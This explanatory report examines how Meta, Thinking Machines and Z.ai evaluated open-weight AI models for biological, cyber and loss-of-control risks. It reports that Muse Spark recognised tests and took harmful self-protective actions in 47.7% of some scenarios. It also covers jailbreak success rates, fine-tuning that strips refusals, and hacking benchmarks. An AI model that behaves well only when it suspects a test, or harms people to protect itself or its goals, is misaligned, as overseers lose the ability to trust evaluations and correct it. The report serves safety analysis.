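OpenAI tested whether it could make gpt-oss-120b dangerous because it intended to publish the weights. Meta skipped that kind of test when it evaluated Muse Spark, its first Muse model, because it was keeping the weights private. Meta then released a small open model trained to imitate Spark, and inferred two of that model's three risk ratings from Spark's ratings. In October 2026, six months after evaluating Spark, Meta published the weights of a newer version of it.

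Muse Spark came out on 8 April 2026 as the model behind Meta's assistant, Meta AI. Meta had published the weights of Llama 2 and many later Llama models, but it offered Spark to other companies only through a private preview for selected partners. Fortune (2026) noted that this made Spark even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. It has kept the original Spark and another model, Muse Wonder, closed.

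| Model | Parameters | Date in 2026 | Access | Safety evidence Meta published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | Not given | 8 April | Closed | A full report, dated 28 April |
| Muse Glimmer | 29.6 billion | 10 August | Open, Apache 2.0 licence | A model card with one tested and two inferred risk ratings |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion, of which 42 billion are active for each token | 15 October | Open, Meta's own licence with some commercial limits | A model card on the day, with a full report to follow |

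Meta also made closed variants of Spark. In June it published the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers only the tests most relevant to the Contemplating variant's abilities and use. Meta rated this variant at the same risk levels as the original Spark. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers a version that Meta offered to outside developers.

### Meta's framework

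Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a policy on catastrophic risks, contained the rules for these decisions. Its second version is dated 7 April 2026, the day before Spark's launch. It covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control, and describes the outcomes Meta wants to prevent in each area. In chemistry and biology, these range from unskilled people obtaining known weapons to well-resourced groups developing new biological ones. In cybersecurity, they include ruinous attacks on well-defended organisations and fraud on a very large scale. Under loss of control, Meta considers whether it could lose the ability to evaluate a model before deployment or to monitor it in use.

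Meta rates each model before applying safeguards. The rating is "moderate or lower" if the model could not substantially contribute to any of these outcomes, and "high" if deploying it could. It is "critical" if merely continuing to develop the model could contribute, or if the model would be the essential factor in such an outcome and Meta could not reduce the risk. Meta may deploy a high-rated model once it confirms that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

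In the previous version, from February 2025, the instruction for high-rated models was "Do not release." It is now "Deploy with mitigations." Meta also lowered the bar for a high rating, which used to require that a model "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and now requires only that it contribute substantially to one. More models will therefore be rated high, but the rating restricts Meta less. Spark received a high rating under the new rules and was released with safeguards. It might also have been released under the old rules, since it might not have met their definition of high.

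The director of alignment and risk and the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, make the main decisions. The director runs the risk assessments and reports to Wang. Either can ask for more tests or safeguards, but deployment needs Wang's approval. Before signing off on Spark, both consulted Meta's legal, policy, risk and compliance teams. The person in charge of testing therefore had a formal role in the decision, and Meta did not disclose a similar role for Llama 2 34B.

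Meta has a separate standard for open weights. When it tests a model's safeguards, it assumes that attackers can only send prompts if the model is closed, but can also train the model further if its weights are open. If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, it has committed to training the model in each dangerous field to estimate how capable it could become, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. It has also committed to updating a model's safety report promptly if the model goes from closed to open.

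### Spark's high rating in chemistry and biology

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated Spark high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards and moderate or lower after them. It rated Spark moderate or lower for cybersecurity and loss of control.

The high rating was partly precautionary. Spark's results were too good for Meta to rule out that it could help someone make a weapon, but Meta did not claim to have shown that it could. Spark scored well above human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. It also did well on Meta's "bottleneck" tests, which cover the practical steps where would-be attackers normally fail.

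Meta then added several safeguards. Spark refused dangerous requests, and other systems looked for users who kept making them and for suspicious patterns of activity over time. Meta withheld some details of these safeguards to avoid making them easier to evade. On BioTIER, a set of requests for information that could support biological weapons, Spark refused or answered safely 98.0% of the time, compared with 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meta's framework gives 80% as an example of an acceptable score.

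The 98.0% figure measures the whole deployed service, including the safeguards on Meta's servers. It doesn't show how often the model would have refused without those safeguards, which is what matters once people can download the weights.

Meta also limited its tests to the way it was deploying Spark. It did no malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that users would have no access to the weights. It postponed a full assessment of whether Spark could help skilled groups develop new biological weapons until a future deployment made one necessary. These omissions were reasonable for a closed assistant, but they meant that the April report could not support publishing the weights. Meta promised additional reports if it released substantially different versions.

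### When a model recognises a test

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined a version of Spark from shortly before its launch. Spark recognised that it was being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness, at the highest rate Apollo had ever observed. It called some scenarios traps designed to check its alignment and reasoned that it should be honest because this was a test. If a model behaves well for that reason, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave with real users.

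Meta found that Spark's awareness of being tested had affected its behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. Spark mentioned that it might be in a test in 19.8% of its answers on public benchmarks, but only 2.0% on Meta's internal ones. Meta thought the public availability of the test materials might have contributed to the higher rate, presumably because Spark had seen some of them in training. On the internal tests of dangerous capabilities, Spark almost never mentioned being tested.

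This is fairly reassuring about Spark's capability ratings, but the method detects awareness of being tested only when the model states it. Meta acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out. Spark does not seem exceptionally good at telling tests from real use. On a separate test of that ability, it scored 42.9, close to GPT-5.4's 43.8 and far below the 90.4 of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Apollo may have found Spark unusual because it so readily mentioned being tested.

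Awareness of being tested matters more for tests of how a model chooses to behave. In one, which places a model in situations where it might harm people to protect itself or its goals, Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did 51.4% of the time. Meta's framework gives 50% as an example of the most it would accept from a model with certain advanced abilities. Spark was 2.3 points below that, so behaving even slightly better because it suspected a test could have kept it within the limit. Meta did not report that this happened. It also noted that the scenarios were not yet relevant to Meta AI, which did not let Spark act so independently.

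### Glimmer's ratings

Muse Glimmer, which Meta distilled from Spark, runs on a good home computer. Meta designed it for agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks over many steps. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's model card for the compressed versions, Glimmer does not count as "Frontier AI" under the company's framework because it is generally less capable than Spark. The framework's special tests for open weights therefore did not apply. Meta rated Glimmer anyway "as a matter of prudence", and the rating was moderate or lower in all three domains.

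Meta tested Glimmer directly for chemical and biological risk. It inferred Glimmer's cybersecurity and loss-of-control ratings from Spark's, reasoning that Glimmer was broadly weaker. This division makes sense because Spark was below the high threshold in cybersecurity and loss of control but above it in chemistry and biology, so Meta could not have used Spark's chemical and biological rating to conclude that Glimmer was below the threshold.

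The table compares Glimmer's scores with those Meta reported for Spark in April and with those of two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 and Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3. The scores are percentages, and a higher score means a more capable model.

| Test | Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Kimi K3 | Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5 | 50.6 | 58.9 | 54.4 |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3 | 54.0 | 59.6 | 55.7 |
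| Virology (VCT) | 37.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 49.7 |
| Biological hazards (WMDP-Bio) | 86.5 | 85.9 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| Chemical hazards (WMDP-Chem) | 75.2 | 80.5 | 84.2 | 85.6 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 87.3 |

Glimmer scored below Spark and Kimi K3 on all six tests and below Gemma 4 on four. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats, which is an argument from marginal risk. Glimmer was also rated moderate or lower on the bottleneck tests, but the card doesn't give the scores. Glimmer trailed Spark by only 3.4 points on human pathogens and 1.9 on biological hazards, so Glimmer's low rating and Spark's high one must depend mostly on the remaining tests, including the bottleneck tests.

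Glimmer's inferred cybersecurity rating has a weakness that OpenAI's inference about gpt-oss-20b did not, because Meta had rated Spark only as a closed model, while OpenAI had started from a maliciously fine-tuned one. Meta gave Spark a moderate rating mainly because of its limited ability, but also cited Spark's refusals and Meta's monitoring for misuse. Meta can't count on either of these safeguards when Glimmer runs on a home computer.

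Spark's cybersecurity results were weak enough that this probably made little difference. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes an outside evaluation that included CyScenarioBench, a set of realistic attacks with several stages. Meta reports that Spark scored zero on it. Fine-tuning had also done little to improve gpt-oss's hacking skills. But Meta built Glimmer specifically for long tasks with software tools, which hacking also requires, so Glimmer may be closer to Spark in hacking than in biology. A direct test would have been cheap compared with training the model.

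Loss-of-control risk is harder to infer from relative ability because it also depends on a model's tendencies, and a weaker model's tendencies are not necessarily better. Glimmer learned from Spark's outputs and might have picked up Spark's habit of remarking on tests or its willingness to take harmful actions in some scenarios. Meta's framework still permits the inference because it gives a moderate rating to any model that lacks certain abilities, whatever its tendencies. That is sensible for catastrophic risks, but the rating doesn't describe how Glimmer behaves, which matters to someone who lets it manage their files.

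The card shows two more differences between what Meta tested and what people downloaded. For common uses such as chatbots, Meta evaluated Glimmer with filters on its inputs and outputs. It recommends that developers add such filters, but a person who downloads the weights may use none. Meta also published two compressed versions, at about four bits per parameter, and found that their accuracy on 15 common benchmarks fell by an average of 0.2% and 1.0%. These small losses make a large change in refusals less likely, but the card does not list separate refusal results for the compressed versions.

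### Zuckerberg's case for open weights

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published the day the company released Glimmer, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg justified opening models by arguing that AI is safest when many people have it. If only one person had a superhuman hacking system, he said, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, defenders would use it to find and fix the flaws first. He thought it would be most dangerous for a few laboratories to keep powerful models to themselves.

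The argument is strongest in cybersecurity, where defenders can patch software and usually have more computing power than attackers. Hugging Face, for example, used open models to investigate the break-in that summer. But the argument depends on defenders acting first, and many organisations take months to install patches. Zuckerberg accepted that critical systems needed strengthening in the near term, and proposed that developers give the government early versions of their models for this purpose.

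He was less certain about biology. He wrote that people had been able to make harmful compounds for decades and had rarely done so, perhaps because there was little profit in it. He wanted governments to focus on controlling dangerous materials and approving new treatments faster. He thought Meta should change its strategy if harmful cases began to appear.

There are two problems with this. First, if attacks were rare partly because few people had the skill to carry them out, the past is a weak guide to models that supply that skill, which are the kind Meta's own framework covers. Second, a company can change its strategy only for models it hasn't yet published.

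Zuckerberg also had commercial and national reasons. Fortune (2026) describes the essay as an apparent jab at OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that he saw open models as critical to competing with China's DeepSeek and Moonshot. He argued that the country could lose its lead if American models were delayed by even a month. These reasons all favour publishing sooner, and safety testing takes time, but they do not make his safety argument wrong.

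### From closed Spark to Spark Open

Meta promised in August to publish the weights of Spark 1.2 and, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), expected to do so within a few weeks. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release on 15 October, just over nine weeks after the promise. Meta said the model had met the release thresholds in its framework, by then renamed the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and had received extra safety training because its weights would be open.

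This was consistent with Meta's statement in April that it hoped to open later versions. But Meta had also rated Spark high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and some of the safeguards that lowered the rating worked only on Meta's own servers, so an open release needed something to replace them.

Meta's own explanation is that the published model received extra safety training. This should make it refuse dangerous requests more often, which helps against people who download it and simply ask. The training is less convincing as protection against the attackers that Meta's April framework assumes for open weights, since further training removed almost all of gpt-oss's refusals. Meta also recommends a tool for fine-tuning Spark Open in the same announcement. Unless Meta has found a much more durable kind of safety training, the extra refusals will mostly stop people who make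 no serious effort to remove them.

The open model was also a newer version, but that alone would probably make the problem harder. Meta calls Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, and Spark 1.2 is unlikely to contain less biological knowledge than the original unless Meta deliberately removed some. Meta did not mention doing so in the announcement.

Meta may instead have judged the risk differently, since opening Spark adds less risk if similar models are already public. By August, Kimi K3 was about as capable as the original Spark in the table above, ahead on three tests and behind on three. Open models had come close even by April. On the bottleneck tests, Meta compared Spark with three unnamed open models. The best of them scored 53.3 to Spark's 66.7 on chemical threats and 56.3 to Spark's 50.0 on biological ones, and the two tied at 92.0 on carrying out an attack.

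The April framework mostly ruled out that argument. It defines a catastrophic outcome as one that people could not achieve with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". Meta was therefore supposed to compare each model with a world without such AI, which excludes Kimi K3 from the baseline. But Meta had already used rival open models to argue that Glimmer was safe to publish. It may have done the same for Spark Open, or changed the baseline when it renamed the framework.

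The most likely explanation seems to be a change of judgement, together with some extra training. The best way to show otherwise would be to train Spark Open on dangerous material and publish the results, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

On the day of the release, Meta published detailed results in a model card and said a full evaluation report would be "available soon", so people could download the weights before they could read the report. The original Spark's report also appeared late, 20 days after launch, but Meta could still have restricted Spark if readers had found a serious mistake. When Meta launched Spark, it promised that its reports would explain where its evaluations fell short. That explanation is most useful to outsiders before an irreversible decision such as releasing the weights.

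### Which safeguards survive publication

Meta said that Spark's refusals in April came from filtering its training data, from safety training, and from guardrails on the system around it. The table shows what would happen to these and to Meta's other safeguards if someone downloaded the weights.

| Safeguard | Where it works | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | In the weights | Remains, though further training can restore some knowledge |
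| Training to refuse | In the weights | Remains until a user removes it |
| Filters on requests and answers | On the server | Remain only if whoever runs the model adds their own |
| Detection of persistent misuse | On the server | Lost on private computers |
| Monitoring of long-term activity | On the server | Lost on private computers |

In Meta's April results, jailbreaks for cyberattacks succeeded against Spark itself 9.0% of the time and against the complete Meta AI service 8.2% of the time. The server added little protection in this test, so most of the protection would remain if Meta published the weights, until somebody fine-tuned the model. Spark itself did worse on a broader test of forbidden requests, in which another AI model adapted its attack over several messages. That attacker succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% against GPT-5.4 and 31.7% against Claude Opus 4.6.

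Meta also hired an outside red team, which found a handful of working jailbreaks. Meta says it patched most of them in Meta AI before launch, but does not specify in its summary whether the patches changed the weights or only the surrounding service. The difference hardly matters for a closed model, but if the weights were released, patches to the service would not block the jailbreaks in copies that people run themselves.

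Opening the model also changed which earlier results mattered. In April, Meta described its agent tests of Spark as a baseline for the future, because Meta AI could not yet use people's own tools and accounts in the ways those tests assumed. Spark did fairly badly on some of them, complying with 26.0% of harmful tasks on the AgentHarm benchmark, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.4 and 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta built Spark Open for agent work, and its users can connect it to whatever they like. The extra safety training may have improved its behaviour, so the April figures don't directly apply to it, but they show what most needed retesting.

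People can run Spark Open privately as well as through hosting companies. Meta advertises that it fits on two Mac Studio desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights would fill 1,632 gigabytes, so the desktop version must use about 10 bits or fewer. A model of this size would once have needed a data centre, which limited private misuse to people with a lot of money. Fine-tuning the model still takes far more hardware than running it, but only one person has to fine-tune it and share the result.

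Apollo and Irregular tested the closed Spark, and their findings may not apply to a newer version with different safety training. Open weights make it easier for outsiders to repeat such tests, because they can examine Spark Open without Meta's permission and fine-tune it to check whether its safeguards last.

### The plan for independent directors

Zuckerberg wrote in his August essay that no one, including him, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. He said Meta was giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for model releases and to review whether each release met them. Under the April framework, the board had only general oversight, while the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk approved releases.

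The change could matter most for open weights. If directors approve the criteria in advance, executives will find it harder to loosen them when a competitor publishes something impressive. Directors also face less pressure to launch than the chief AI officer, who is responsible for both Meta's models and the process for evaluating them. But they would depend on Meta's staff for evidence, and few company directors can tell whether a fine-tuning test was thorough, so they would need their own technical advisers, or at least direct access to the testers.

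The directors' independence is also limited, because Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholders' votes and can replace directors who refuse him. He acknowledges that Meta is a "founder-controlled company". If the public heard about a refusal, the embarrassment might still deter him from overriding it.

Spark Open was the first large model whose weights Meta published after announcing the plan. In its October announcement, Meta says the model met the framework's thresholds, but doesn't mention the directors or say who approved the criteria.

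## Inkling, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, judged against models already public

Meta defended the release of Muse Glimmer partly by comparing it with stronger models that anyone could already download. Thinking Machines, the company Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, made that comparison the main test for its first model, Inkling. It published Inkling's weights on 15 July 2026 and those of a smaller variant, Inkling-Small, on 30 July.

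Thinking Machines explains in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that neither model was among the most capable available, so it mainly asked whether the marginal risk of publishing the weights would be material. It also considered whether the models' handling of images and sound, or the ease of running and customising them, could make a harmful ability easier to use.

### How Thinking Machines tested the two Inklings

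Thinking Machines' own tests had three tracks. The first covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tested both a model's knowledge and its ability to apply it in realistic settings. The second covered general misuse, including harmful tasks for a model that controls software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The company reports that both variants performed in line with other open-weight models on every track.

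Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for ways to make it break Thinking Machines' rules on general misuse. Handshake AI tested how it responds to vulnerable users on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested. It had also examined Muse Spark.

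Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study to estimate the worst the models could do. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes versions with their refusals suppressed, a step that resembles the first stage of OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

The internal tests and the fine-tuning study covered both variants, but it is less clear whether the outside testing did. Thinking Machines writes that the four organisations tested "Inkling", a name it uses both for the larger model and for the pair. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) mentions external testing but names no testers, and its safety section repeats the one in the Inkling card almost word for word. The company may have repeated every test on the smaller model or reused the text. A reader can't tell whether FAR.AI, for instance, tried to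 get hacking help from Inkling-Small.

Inkling-Small came out later because Thinking Machines was still testing it when Inkling was ready. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, quotes the company's promise to publish the weights "once that work is complete". The company published them 15 days later. Meta had given a similar reason for withholding Llama 2 34B, but never published the results or the weights.

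### A smaller model that is not weaker

The two model cards contain enough scores to compare the variants with each other and with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. The first five rows of the table measure ability and the last three measure behaviour. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Inkling | Inkling-Small | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
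| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 77.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |
| Harder software repairs (SWE-bench Pro) | 54.3 | 55.9 | 62.1 |
| Tasks on a command line (Terminal Bench 2.1) | 63.8 | 64.7 | 82.7 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 87.2 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 43.9 | 20.6 | 38.1 |
| Safe responses to hostile prompts (FORTRESS) | 78.0 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
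| Helpful responses to harmless look-alikes (FORTRESS) | 95.9 | 96.9 | 90.0 |
| Resistance to known jailbreaks (StrongReject) | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.5 |

OpenAI could reasonably infer the dangerous capabilities of gpt-oss-20b from those of the 120b, because the smaller model was weaker at nearly everything. The same inference would have failed for Inkling-Small. It has less than a third of Inkling's parameters, yet it scores slightly higher on all three software tests and on the science questions, and it falls far behind only on factual recall. Testing only the larger model for hacking ability would have given Thinking Machines no good basis for clearing the smaller one, so the company had reason to wait for separate results.

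Inkling-Small is also easier to run. Compressed to about four bits per parameter, it needs 180 gigabytes of graphics memory and fits on a single high-end Nvidia chip, while the compressed Inkling needs 600. This could have counted against releasing Inkling-Small if a similar model had not already been public. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters to Inkling-Small's 276 billion, scores the same on a general index of ability and gives safe responses to only 32.0% of the hostile FORTRESS prompts. Someone who wanted a model of that size and ability that would comply with harmful requests already had a better option.

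There is less evidence for comparing audio abilities. Thinking Machines gives no audio scores for rival open models in the Inkling card. The Inkling-Small card gives them for only one, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5, which does worse than Inkling-Small on all three tests. The Inkling models may therefore have improved on the speech understanding already available in public models. But they output only text, so they can't imitate anyone's voice.

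Neither card gives scores for dangerous knowledge, hacking or the versions with suppressed refusals, the results that matter most to the claim about marginal risk. Willison found the Inkling card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the last phase of Inkling's training used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 gave safe responses to only 54.1% of the hostile FORTRESS prompts, but Inkling does not seem to have picked up its weaker refusals.

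### Widening access by type of user

Thinking Machines does not think a comparison with public models will be enough for stronger models. It proposes to widen access to the stronger models by type of user, whereas OpenAI released GPT-2 one size at a time.

Defenders would get access first, sending prompts to a model on the developer's servers to find and patch the flaws it can exploit. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could write complete exploits without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trusted organisations that received it found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Under Thinking Machines' proposal, vetted defenders could also fine-tune the model to build protective tools, and vetted safety researchers could examine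 its internals under controlled conditions. The general public would get monitored access, which would show the developer what kinds of misuse to expect. The developer might publish the weights only after these stages, and could stop at any of them.

When a developer widens access one group of users at a time, every group uses the same model, so what the developer learns applies directly to the weights it may publish. OpenAI's evidence from the public use of GPT-2, by contrast, always concerned a smaller variant than the one it would release next. The evidence about misuse is still incomplete, because a careful criminal who knows that the developer is watching will wait for the weights.

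The proposed stage between prompt-only access and publishing the weights depends on services that let customers fine-tune a model without receiving its weights. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal. Its technical argument is sound, since a company that hosts a model can monitor its use and cut off users. Thinking Machines also admits that fine-tuning lets someone misusing a model do more than prompting alone.

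Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, or what would halt the process, though it plans to publish a more detailed framework. Apart from giving testers early access, it did not take Inkling through these stages, and it released the weights for download on the day Tinker began offering the model. This was consistent with its judgment that others had already published models at least as dangerous.

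### What Z.ai reported about GLM-5.2, and what others found

That judgement is only as reliable as the evidence about the other models. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Three weeks later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also notes that Z.ai had reported no benchmark results for hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to attackers who try to hijack the model while it uses software tools. Z.ai may have tested these things privately, but it had not reported any results even though some of its staff helped write the framework in which Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open models be more cautious than developers of closed ones.

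CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers. One test gave the model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Chrome, and measured how far it could turn each one into a working attack. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, while Claude Opus 4.8 earned 38.1%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. On 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%, and the three closed models solved between 48.4% and 70.5%. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be about level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

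GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on whether a request was openly malicious. CAISI wrote 30 requests that were, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused none of the 10 V8 tasks CAISI gave it, which involve building attacks but include no statement of criminal intent. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. None of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded.

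A refusal benchmark made of overtly harmful prompts would miss this weakness. GLM-5.2 looks about as cautious as Inkling-Small in Thinking Machines' results, which don't show that it will write exploits for anyone who asks in a neutral tone. CAISI regards its own results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it didn't test a copy with the refusals removed.

CAISI also had to choose which variant of GLM-5.2 to test. It ran the model at 8 bits per parameter because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own users, although a 16-bit version is also public. To check that compression had not weakened the model, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on a science benchmark and a mathematics benchmark. This is a good check on ability but a weaker one on refusals, which could differ between the two versions without affecting either score.

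Private companies also tested the model. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a self-hosted copy that solved three tasks requiring several linked exploitation steps and showed skill in reverse engineering and cryptography. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports a test by the security company Semgrep, in which models searched code for flaws that let one user open another user's records. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that combines the share of real flaws a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Two setups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%, but Semgrep's purpose-built system scored 53% to 61%.

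The last figure matters for marginal risk because the software around a model can add as much capability as a better model does. People can keep building tools for weights already public, so the risk from those weights may grow without a new release.

### How far open models trail in hacking

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, estimated that open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the earlier lag at six to ten months, for open models released between January and September 2025.

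The first of AISI's two kinds of test consisted of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. Another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

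The second kind of test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model made 10 attempts. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. The four-to-seven-month range therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than open models in general.

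AISI and CAISI used different tasks and both placed GLM-5.2 near Opus 4.6, at least on the shorter tasks, so the result is fairly secure. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to get the most out of them. But the simulated network had no defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI also warned that the lag might not hold for the much larger jump in ability with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

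The open models were more attractive than the lag suggests because they cost less. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The gap was larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28. An attacker, or a small organisation checking its own code, could make more than 40 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, and so may not need the better model.

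### Kimi K3 joins the comparison

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came too late to be a standard for Inkling. Moonshot had announced it would publish the weights at the end of July, and AISI planned to test them then. Thinking Machines instead compared Inkling's refusals with those of two earlier models, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6.

K2.6 shows how little such a comparison can reveal. It scored 99.8% on StrongReject, the highest of the nine models in the Inkling card, including the best closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet it appears to be the model that Mindgard's researcher talked into giving instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. Its resistance to a fixed list of known jailbreaks did not predict how it would respond to a person who adapted each attempt to its last answer.

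By 10 August, Kimi K3 was part of the baseline of public models used to judge new releases. Meta used it in its case for releasing Muse Glimmer, and Meta's outside tests found K3 about as strong in biology and chemistry as the closed Muse Spark. Those tests measured K3's knowledge, but a developer that cites K3 to justify its own release also needs to know how readily K3 helps with dangerous requests and what fine-tuning can add.

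### Why withholding may achieve little

Suppose R(P) is the expected harm when a set of models P is public. Adding model m carries a marginal risk of R(P + m) − R(P), which the developer should weigh against the benefits of publishing it. If someone who wants to write malware can already download a model that does it equally well, the marginal risk is close to zero. Withholding m would not hinder that person, and hospitals, researchers and small companies would go without a model they could run themselves.

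This reasoning is sound if the models are comparable for the particular harm in question. A new model might be no better at biology but much cheaper to run, or able to process recordings that the old one could not. The developer also has to compare the models as attackers would use them, with refusals removed and some extra training. OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss was imperfect in this respect because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only OpenAI's own model.

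Expected releases can also distort the comparison. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous unreleased models. If each assumes the other is about to publish, each can claim its own release would change nothing. Both then publish, although either might have held back if it had counted only models already available to download. An announced release date, such as Moonshot's for Kimi K3, makes this mistake easier.

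Even a sound comparison with public models goes out of date. If AISI's estimate is right, a company that withholds the most capable hacking model only delays public access to that ability by several months, though defenders may be able to use that time to patch their systems.

### How each release raises the baseline

The main objection to marginal risk is that the increases can add up when every developer uses it. The sum of the differences R(P + m) − R(P) over a series of releases is the total change in risk from the first set of public models to the last, and limiting each difference does not limit that total.

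Suppose the models now public create a risk of 100 in some unit, and each developer may release a model that raises the current risk by up to 5%. If every release adds the full 5%, the first takes the risk to 105 and the second to just over 110. After 12 releases it is about 180, although every developer stayed within the limit. A fixed ceiling of 120 would have stopped the fourth release, which takes the risk to almost 122.

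Inkling did not raise the baseline in this way for most purposes, since GLM-5.2 was already stronger on most of the ability tests Thinking Machines published. The baseline rises when a developer publishes a model better than anything public, and that developer may not have considered marginal risk at all. Thinking Machines tested carefully and then relied on a comparison with models from companies that may have tested less. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes a similar problem, in which a developer's safety case rested on "a moving target" and its own internal framework. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

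A counterargument is that each release also helps defenders. In the example, if every new model also helped defenders enough to cut the harm by 5%, the level after 12 releases would be about 97, slightly lower than at the start. Risk would accumulate only if attackers gained more than defenders. The kind of work in Semgrep's test could help defenders, since a company that finds a flaw in its own code can fix it before anyone exploits it.

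But the two effects may not arrive at the same time. An attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a defender has to find a flaw, write a patch and persuade everyone to install it. Thinking Machines says the net effect on security is uncertain and that chemistry and biology involve similar trade-offs. The reply is weaker there, because no patch protects people from a pathogen. A fixed ceiling like the one OpenAI used for gpt-oss addresses the accumulation directly, provided the developer keeps to it when competitors don't.

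### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was better at hacking than any model in the public baseline. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had specifically trained it to find security flaws. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 14 August Z.ai said it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments.

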